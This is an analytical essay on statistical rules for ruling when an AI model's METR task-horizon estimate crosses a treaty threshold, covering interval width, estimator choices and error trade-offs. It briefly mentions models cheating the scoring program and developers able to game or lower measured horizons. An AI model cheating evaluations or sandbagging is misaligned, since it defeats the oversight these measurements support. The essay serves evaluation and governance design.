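# Statistical decision rules for declaring an AI task-horizon threshold crossed

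## What a task-horizon threshold is and what has to be decided

A task horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 as the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks on which a system has a predicted 50% chance of success. A task-horizon threshold is a value of that measure, written T, at which a duty begins. The duty might be to report, to admit inspectors or, in the strictest version, to halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

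Under such an agreement, somebody, presumably an international body, would have to rule on whether a model had crossed T. This is difficult because evaluators can't observe a horizon directly. They infer it from a sample of tasks, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. As of December 2026, no known agreement in force ties any duty to a task horizon, so the body would have no precedent to follow.

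### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, it falls back on expert guesses or on times from its own quality checks. It then equips an AI model with tools, runs it six times on every task in a suite of more than a hundred, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

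p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance is one half, whatever the value of b. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter: h divided by 4^(1/b).

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

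GPT-5's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. It is not how long the model can run unattended, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't measure the share of jobs a model could take over, because METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The human times are those of a newcomer without background knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than an experienced employee does in a day. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a team could split them up.

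Anyone drafting a threshold would therefore have to name the task suite as well as the number. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model could be far above T in programming and far below it in another field.

### Estimates, intervals and the two ways to be wrong

The value of h that best fits the data is the point estimate. Evaluators report it with a confidence interval, a range built by a procedure that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a point estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to the newest models being able to complete nearly all the tasks in the suite. By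 May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

If an agreement had set T at 10 hours, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would be above the threshold, but the data would also be consistent with a true horizon of 6 hours. If T were 40 hours, the estimate would be well below it, but a true horizon of 60 hours would still be possible.

A false alarm occurs when the ruling body declares a crossing while the true horizon is below T, and developers stop work that the agreement allowed. A missed crossing occurs when the true horizon is above T but the body declares nothing, or declares it late, and training continues in the region the parties had agreed to avoid. For a given amount of evidence, a rule that makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

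How much a late declaration matters depends on the doubling time, the time in which the longest measured horizon doubles. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. They now grow faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

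If a horizon estimate is too low by a factor of k, a body that relies on it will declare the crossing late by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. At 3.6 months per doubling, an underestimate by a factor of two delays the declaration by 3.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were at the top of its interval rather than at the point estimate, the delay would be almost nine months.

A threshold concerns the level of the time horizon, which is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

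### The two-month proposal

The proposal that most directly needs a ruling appeared online in 2026 as a criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets it by being, in effect, a superhuman research scientist, or by making model generations improve five times as fast for several months. The critic's first complaint is that both criteria come too late. At five times the normal pace, six months would bring 30 months of ordinary progress before the threshold is met. Both criteria are also hard to measure, since the framework does not define a generational improvement or name a test for a superhuman scientist. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. Finally, OpenAI would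 itself decide whether its model had met the threshold. Outside evaluators examined GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement.

The critic proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, and that an independent body decide when that has happened. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The critic concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends the principle of making a concrete commitment in advance. Governments and companies may also accept a threshold that has not yet been reached more readily than a demand to stop today.

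This is a clearly better basis for a ruling than a phrase like "several months", but it leaves a good deal open. A model could pass a two-month horizon on METR's suite and still be unable to write the research paper used as the comparison, because a paper needs judgment about what is worth doing and METR's horizon tasks mostly have checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

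The two-month threshold is ambiguous because METR counts hours of human work, and "month" could mean a working month or a calendar month. Two months of 40-hour weeks come to about 350 hours, and two calendar months to about 1,460, a difference of about a factor of four. Simple extrapolation from the November figures suggests that if the frontier stands at 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches the lower figure in about eleven months and the higher one in almost nineteen. The proposal's comparison with a researcher's paper suggests working months. Its own extrapolation, at a doubling time of about 3.5 months, leaves roughly two years to prepare, which fits calendar months better, at least if one starts from the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure in May 2026. The threshold will remain uncertain until a treaty text specifies which kind of month it means, which would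 take one sentence.

The proposal's most serious omission is that it does not say whether "passes two months" refers to the point estimate, the lower end of the interval or the upper end. If an estimate of exactly 350 hours had an interval with the same proportions as that of Opus 4.6, the interval would run from about 155 hours to about 1,900, or from four working weeks to eleven working months. Longer tasks in the suite may narrow that range, though METR's November post has "and are getting harder to measure" in its title. The critic objects to wide intervals elsewhere, rejecting OpenAI's criterion partly because a published estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress has a 95% interval whose top is about three times its bottom, whereas the same ratio for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve.

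A dispute over a different threshold shows what can happen without a rule. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's investigation of the company that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR estimated a speed-up of about two, and according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Both readings are defensible because the estimate falls on the threshold and the plausible range extends well to both sides. The policy's two conditions, as Cotra summarises them, don't specify how sure anyone has to be that the threshold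 has been crossed.

### Other places to draw the line

Most proposals for international agreements avoid measuring capability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that they largely rely on controlling hardware, in some cases with a limit on computation. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do. They use computation because it is relatively easy to define and measure, and because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

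That second reason applies fully to horizons. Evaluators can test only a model that exists, so a horizon threshold always takes effect one model late, halting whatever the developer would have trained next. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, publishes horizons only for public models, and skips some of those, so a ruling body would want earlier access. A fixed limit on computation, however, permits steadily stronger models, because the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to a trend Scher and colleagues cite. To prevent this, the parties must keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, and Scher and colleagues' draft does both.

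OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a third quantity, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity and proposes that they commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

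Critics soon found problems with a perplexity limit. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. A more serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's published curve, though almost three years separate them. A perplexity limit would have barely reflected the arrival of reasoning models. A task horizon does reflect such gains, because METR tests the finished system.

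Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A complete regime would have to mitigate these, and on this view one number is not enough. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports three measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. These measurements are aids to public understanding, and using them as a trigger would require a threshold for each and a rule for conflicting results.

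Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Unusually, they state that they would rather count harmless work against the cap than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The two-month proposal states no preference between these errors.

### What a rule has to settle

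Any rule for declaring that a model has crossed a horizon threshold involves four choices, which the parties should ideally make before they know whose model is in question. First, they must choose whether the body compares T with the point estimate or with the lower or upper end of the interval. Second, they must decide whether the body has to show that a model is above the threshold or the developer has to show that it is below. With an interval as wide as that of Opus 4.6, this choice alone could decide the outcome. Third, they must set the rates of false alarms and missed crossings they will accept, given that halting too early and halting too late harm different people in different ways. Fourth, they must agree on what evidence to consider, since a body that looks only at the newest model's score may rule differently from one that also weighs earlier models, the growth trend and measures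 such as perplexity.

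## How uncertain a task-horizon estimate is, and why

All four choices depend on how far a published horizon may lie from the true one. METR's 95% interval measures only how much the estimate might have changed had METR written a different set of tasks of the same kind. For the strongest models, it extends from about half the estimate to three or more times the estimate. It leaves out uncertainty in the human times and the shape of the fitted curve, although reasonable changes to either can move an estimate by a third.

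### From test results to an interval

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry for METR, details the calculation for Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR was using at the time. The suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection of software tasks called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. They fall into 79 families of similar tasks.

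In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically attempted each task, but that METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time for 29% of the tasks.

To fit the logistic curve from the previous section, with its slope now written β, METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

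where the sum runs over tasks, p is the chance of success that the curve predicts for a task, S is the share of runs the model passed on it, and w is the task's weight. The weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits each AI model separately.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new suite. The procedure picks 79 families at random from the 79, with repeats allowed, so on average about 50 different families appear. It picks tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. It then refits the curve and records h. The interval is the middle 95% of the values recorded over many repetitions.

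This procedure also determines what "the true horizon" means. Nguyen and Fithian define it by imagining a large population of tasks from which METR drew its suite. The horizon is the human time t at which the model's average success rate, over all tasks of that length in the population, equals one half. The interval applies only to that population and does not measure performance on software work in general or how dangerous a model is.

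### Why more tasks help and more runs hardly do

Running a model more often on the same tasks is cheaper than adding new tasks but doesn't narrow the interval much, because a model's runs on the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI system and task and found that 83% of the groups were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates given by the fitted curve, about 60% would have been.

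GPT-5's even split near its horizon between tasks always passed, always failed and mixed allows a rough calculation of the effect. If the mixed third are coin tosses, the variance of its average success rate over N such tasks, with n runs on each, is

(1/N) × (1/6 + 1/(12n))

The 1/6 comes from differences between tasks, so more runs per task don't reduce it. Going from six runs per task to twelve lowers the standard error by 2%, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it by 29%. Six runs on one task give about as much information as 1.4 runs on separate tasks.

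The slope of the success curve, β, determines how far an error in the success rate moves the horizon. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. On a curve this shallow, an error of ten percentage points in the success rate near the 50% horizon changes h by a factor of about two. If β were 1.2, the same error would change h by a factor of 1.4.

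Few tasks are long enough to help much in estimating the horizon of a model as strong as Opus 4.6. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's data, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If results on 19 tasks varied as much as GPT-5's did, the standard error in the success rate would be about ten percentage points. The 95% range for the horizon would then extend by a factor of three to four above and below the estimate. METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, but its two sides average about that width. The match is partly luck, because METR's fit also uses shorter tasks and has to estimate the slope.

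In December 2025 the blogger shash42 objected, in *How to game the METR plot*, that people were drawing large conclusions about AI timelines and the race between the United States and China from just 14 tasks. When a range has so few tasks, a developer can visibly raise its model's horizon by solving one or two more.

The same arithmetic suggests that, with a β of 0.6, a ruling body would need about 65 unrelated tasks with lengths near the threshold to get an interval of a factor of two each way. If the threshold is two working months, or 350 hours, and four people attempt each task, measuring the human times alone would take about 91,000 hours, or some 45 years of full-time work. A steeper curve would require fewer tasks, and doubling β would cut the number by three quarters, but nobody knows how steep the curve will be at that length.

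### The published intervals and the ceiling of the suite

The table gives four estimates that METR published between late 2025 and May 2026. The last column gives the log standard error, s, which is the standard error of the natural logarithm of the horizon. Here, s is the natural logarithm of the interval's upper end divided by its lower end, and that logarithm is then divided by 3.92. An interval that runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate has an s of about 0.35.

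| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | about 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 2.4 | 6.8 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after a correction | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 | 0.64 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.48 |

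Every interval extends further above the estimate than below it, even in proportional terms. The lower end is fairly well constrained because the suite has plenty of tasks shorter than the horizon and the model passes most of them. To constrain the upper end, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. If a model passed every run of every task, a higher h would always fit the data better, and there would be no best estimate. Opus 4.6 does fail some runs, but some bootstrap samples leave out the task families it does worst on, and in those samples the fitted horizon is far longer than the longest task.

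Most of the lower half of the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is extrapolation, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve still gives the model a 37% chance on a 30-hour task, and that chance would fall to 20% only at about 120 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't. It quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the Opus 4.6 figure, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

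METR did not consider the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 realistic, but said the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out. Adding tasks to create the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite lowered the upper end from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, while the estimate stayed at about five hours. The intervals widened again when stronger models arrived.

METR gave its estimate for Mythos Preview only as a minimum, so the narrower interval does not indicate a better measurement. When METR added the model to its time-horizon page in May 2026, it also added the warning about values above 16 hours. A ruling body can learn that a model near the ceiling of a suite is above some level, but not by how much.

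METR's remedy was to build longer tasks. In its February progress report (METR, 2026), it noted that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, which yielded the working-week figure, includes much longer tasks. This raises the ceiling on the horizons it can measure, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Few evaluators can pay several experts to spend weeks on each task.

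Cotra doubts that the measure will keep its meaning at such lengths. Splitting the debugging of one failed test among several people is nearly impossible, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and many projects of several person-months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. METR excludes tasks that people could trivially split up, so suitable two-month tasks may be scarce. In the extreme case, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might itself be a two-month task. One METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need. The doubt about what the measure means is a serious problem for a two-month threshold, because it arises at about the point where the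 duty would begin.

### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap repeats the same calculation on resampled data, so it can't reveal a fault in the calculation. The next table compares estimates calculated in different ways from Opus 4.6's results. The first two rows are METR's published estimates, and the rest come from Barry's alternatives. The shared-slope figure is worked back from Barry's noise-adjusted one.

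| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published, 20 February 2026 | about 14.5 h |
| After the correction of 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

**The March correction.** Until 3 March 2026, METR's software multiplied the sum given above by ten, subtracted β², and maximised the result. Subtracting β², a technique called regularisation, favours shallow slopes. For a strong model, most of the tasks lie below the horizon, and a flatter curve through those results crosses 50% success at a longer task length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent estimates by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell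 by about a sixth, and the top of its interval fell from 98 hours to 66. With T at 13 hours, its point estimate would have been above the threshold for eleven days and then below it, although the model hadn't changed.

The fitted logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a task and the model fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the predicted chance was 90%. Flattening the curve reduces this penalty, so the best fit is flatter. Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A developer close to a threshold could exploit this, because making its model more reliable on trivial tasks might lower the measured horizon.

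The opposite happened in March 2025, when METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes even though, as shash42 pointed out, the model had passed around 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours. It had failed everything between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa concedes that two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR had kept the simpler curve partly so that people could understand its methods, which is a reasonable consideration for a treaty too.

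Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that cap success at 99.5% and methods that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When Barry left out one task family at a time and used each method to predict the results on it, the method that gives every AI model the same slope did best. METR's standard method is therefore defensible, but it is not the best predictor among those tested.

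Nguyen and Fithian went further and dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They instead converted human time into difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems in their data. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Their estimates predicted better than the shared-slope method on all twelve of their measures, though for most individual systems there is too little data to confirm the advantage.

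Some of the new horizon estimates for systems in the 2-to-15-minute range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, which is direct evidence that those intervals omit a source of error large enough to matter. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, which is reassuring for a ruling made today but not for one at 350 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty may not continue for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises with task length around the threshold T, a small gain in ability would move a model's horizon from well below T to well above it, and a small measurement error would shift the estimate just as far.

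About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, which would have been the obvious explanation for its high scores. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at such optimisation problems.

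On that reading, the 40% drop is an example of the sampling error that the interval already includes, because four tasks out of 228 can move a horizon by several hours. Training on the test tasks, by contrast, would raise a model's score on the whole affected part of the suite, and resampling the results would not reveal it.

**Noise in the human times.** METR treats t, the time a human needs for a task, as exactly known. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor of one task complains that METR's data list its easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10.

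Random errors of this kind bias the horizon upward as well as making it less certain. The longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that are too high, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry estimated the size of this bias in two ways. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second, Barry added further noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%.

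That extrapolation is fragile. In simulations, adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The result is still somewhat credible because methods that had disagreed gave similar answers after the adjustment. The shared-slope estimate moved by only 6%. Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise puts the estimate at the very bottom of METR's published interval, or slightly below it with one of the alternative curves.

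When ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, the intervals widened by only 14%. For Opus 4.6, that would raise s from 0.64 to about 0.73. The same reanalysis also describes a possible shift in the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The two results are compatible because much of the error averages out if METR's times are too long for some tasks and too short for others, whereas an error by the same factor on every task shifts the horizon by that factor, since the logistic formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. The shift would be 2.3 times if METR's human testers as a group differed from the intended professional by as much as one tester typically differs from another. This is a plausible case, not an estimate of the actual shift.

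Most of Barry's alternatives lower the published horizons, but ErnestScribbler also found an error whose correction raises them. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who gave up or failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18. A ruling body therefore can't assume that published horizons are generally too high.

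**Running and scoring the model.** Before the main test, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software it will act through. METR also limits how much text the model may produce and how long it may take. Afterwards, human reviewers examine runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring program, and correct the scores if needed. These decisions can all affect h, but the bootstrap treats them as fixed. Poor preparation can only hide ability, so it tends to make horizon estimates too low. A developer that wanted a low score could lower the estimate further by withholding help.

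The statistical case favors basing the threshold on the 50% horizon rather than the 80% horizon, though some people would prefer 80% because a worker who fails half the time is not much use. The alternative curves that Barry tried raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, whereas Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% figures are too high by roughly a factor of ten. Moss's reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at the 80% level the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. At the 50% level the two effects cancel if difficulty varies symmetrically around its average, so the error largely disappears.

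### What a rule can assume

A ruling body can treat METR's 95% interval as covering only the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen. Other sources of uncertainty need separate treatment, starting with an agreement on the estimator before anyone tests the model. The agreement would have to specify the suite version, human times, weights, curve, number of runs and how reviewers handle suspected cheating. Otherwise each side could choose among the calculations in the second table after seeing the results. With T at 10 hours, a developer would argue for private tasks and a shared slope, its rivals would argue for METR's standard method, and all of them could cite METR's own work.

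Using a shared slope for all models predicts better than fitting each model separately and is less affected by noise in the human times, but it makes each model's horizon depend on the results of all the others. A new release from one company could then push another company's older model over the threshold. Separate fits avoid this, but their estimates vary more. A reasonable compromise would be to estimate the shared slope once, from past models, and write it into the agreement.

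Even if the agreement fixes the estimator, the estimator can contain a mistake, as METR's did for a year. The agreement therefore needs a way to correct a mistake. If the parties chose the threshold T using horizons that contained the same mistake, they have to correct T as well as the model's estimated horizon.

How much to allow for systematic error depends on what T means. If T means two months of actual human work, an error shared by all the human times affects the comparison with T. Allowing for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would widen the interval for Opus 4.6 from 5.3–66 hours to about 2.3–152, which is too wide to settle most disputes. If T is instead a score on a named suite with fixed human times, the shared error affects T and the estimate equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. The parties then have to consider the error only when they choose T.

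Defining T in this way doesn't remove errors that affect one model more than another, such as those from the choice of curve, unequal preparation or training on public tasks. For the choice of curve, the spread among Barry's alternatives suggests widening the range by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, which would give Opus 4.6 a range of 3.5 to 99 hours. No published figure covers unequal preparation or training on public tasks, so evaluators would have to address them with preparation rules and private tasks.

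A threshold tied to one suite also goes out of date quickly. Models outgrew Time Horizon 1.1 within months, and a replacement with different tasks and mostly estimated human times in effect uses a different unit. To convert T to the new suite, the body would have to test the same models on both suites while the old one can still measure them.

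## Three rules: the estimate, its lower bound and its upper bound

Once the parties have fixed the estimator, the ruling body receives a point estimate and an interval for each model and must decide which number to compare with T. Under the point-estimate rule, it declares a crossing when the point estimate is above T. Under the lower-bound rule, it waits until the lower end of the interval is above T, so that nearly all the plausible values are above T. Under the upper-bound rule, it declares a crossing as soon as the upper end is above T, which means it declares one unless the evidence rules it out.

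These are versions of a single rule. Write ĥ for the point estimate and s for the log standard error. The body declares a crossing when

ln ĥ − k·s > ln T

where k is 0 for the point-estimate rule, +1.96 for the lower-bound rule and −1.96 for the upper-bound rule. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The rule uses logarithms because errors in a horizon multiply rather than add, so the natural margin is a factor and not a number of hours. The same condition can be written ĥ > T × e^(k·s). If the interval extends by a factor of two each way, s is ln 2 divided by 1.96, or 0.354. The lower-bound rule then requires an estimate above 2T, and the upper-bound rule an estimate above T/2.

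The right value of k depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering k to 1.645, for example, raises the probability below the lower bound from 2.5% to 5% and shrinks the margin from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.8. "95% confidence" could mean either value of k, so a treaty that uses the phrase should also state k.

### How often each rule leads to a declaration

Suppose a model's true horizon is h, and that ln ĥ follows a normal distribution with mean ln h and standard deviation s. The body declares a crossing if ln ĥ exceeds ln T + k·s. Subtracting ln h from both sides and dividing by s turns the left side into a standard normal quantity Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The condition becomes Z > k − ln(h/T)/s. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the chance of meeting it is

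P(declaration) = Φ( ln(h/T)/s − k )

where Φ(x) is the probability that Z falls below x. The ratio h/T measures how far the true horizon is from the threshold, dividing its logarithm by s expresses that distance in standard errors, and k subtracts the margin. Since Φ(0) is one half, a declaration is as likely as not when the distance equals the margin.

The table gives the results for an interval that runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The second column converts the ratios into hours for a threshold of two working months.

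| True horizon | If T is 350 hours | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T/4 | 88 h | 2.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| T/2 | 175 h | 50% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2T/3 | 233 h | 79% | 13% | 0.1% |
| T | 350 h | 97.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1.5T | 525 h | 99.9% | 87% | 21% |
| 2T | 700 h | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 50% |
| 4T | 1,400 h | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

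In the rows above T, any declaration is a false alarm, and in the rows below it, any failure to declare is a missed crossing. If a model's true horizon is two thirds of the threshold, its developer would face a halt four times in five under the upper-bound rule and one time in a thousand under the lower-bound rule. If the true horizon is one and a half times the threshold, the lower-bound rule misses the crossing about four times in five.

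Each column is the same curve, shifted by a factor of two from the one before. Changing k therefore trades one kind of error for the other without reducing the total uncertainty. Whatever k is, the true horizon has to grow by a factor of four for the chance of a declaration to rise from 2.5% to 97.5%. Only a smaller s narrows that range. Four times as many unrelated tasks would halve s and cut the factor from four to two. With the s of 0.64 that METR's data imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the factor is about twelve.

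Each percentage applies to a single test of a single model with a given true horizon. The share of declarations that are false also depends on how many of the models the body tests are close to the threshold, so it need not be the 2.5% in the row for T.

The formula also assumes that the estimates centre on the true horizon, and the two cautious rules are more sensitive to this assumption than they seem. The noise adjustment that Alexander Barry tried for METR cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. If T means real working time and true horizons are 36% below published estimates, the lower-bound rule's false-alarm rate for a model right at the threshold is about 25%, not 2.5%. ErnestScribbler, by contrast, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by up to 47%. If true horizons are 47% above published estimates, the upper-bound rule misses a model at the threshold about 19% of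 the time. Both calculations use an s of 0.354.

A body that adopted the point-estimate rule would discard information that the evaluators consider essential. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa quoted the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 with its interval and added, "we mean those error bars". But the rule treats the two errors alike, and neither side can accuse the other of choosing a margin to suit its preference. It is also the only one of the three rules whose result doesn't depend on how the evaluators calculated the interval.

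### What a margin costs in months

If the longest measured horizon doubles every D months, it takes D × log₂ m months to grow by a factor of m. A margin of k standard errors therefore moves the ruling by

D × k·s / ln 2

months. A factor of two is one doubling, which takes about 3.6 months at the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured. Under the lower-bound rule, the frontier would be 3.6 months past the threshold before a declaration became as likely as not, and 7.2 months past it before one became 97.5% likely. Under the upper-bound rule, the even chance comes 3.6 months before the crossing.

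Between 2019 and 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, the same margin would have delayed the ruling by more than six months. Faster progress shortens the delay, but the models' horizon still doubles during it. A party that fears what a model can do should therefore measure the delay in doublings, while a developer whose computers sit idle after an early halt will measure the lost time in months.

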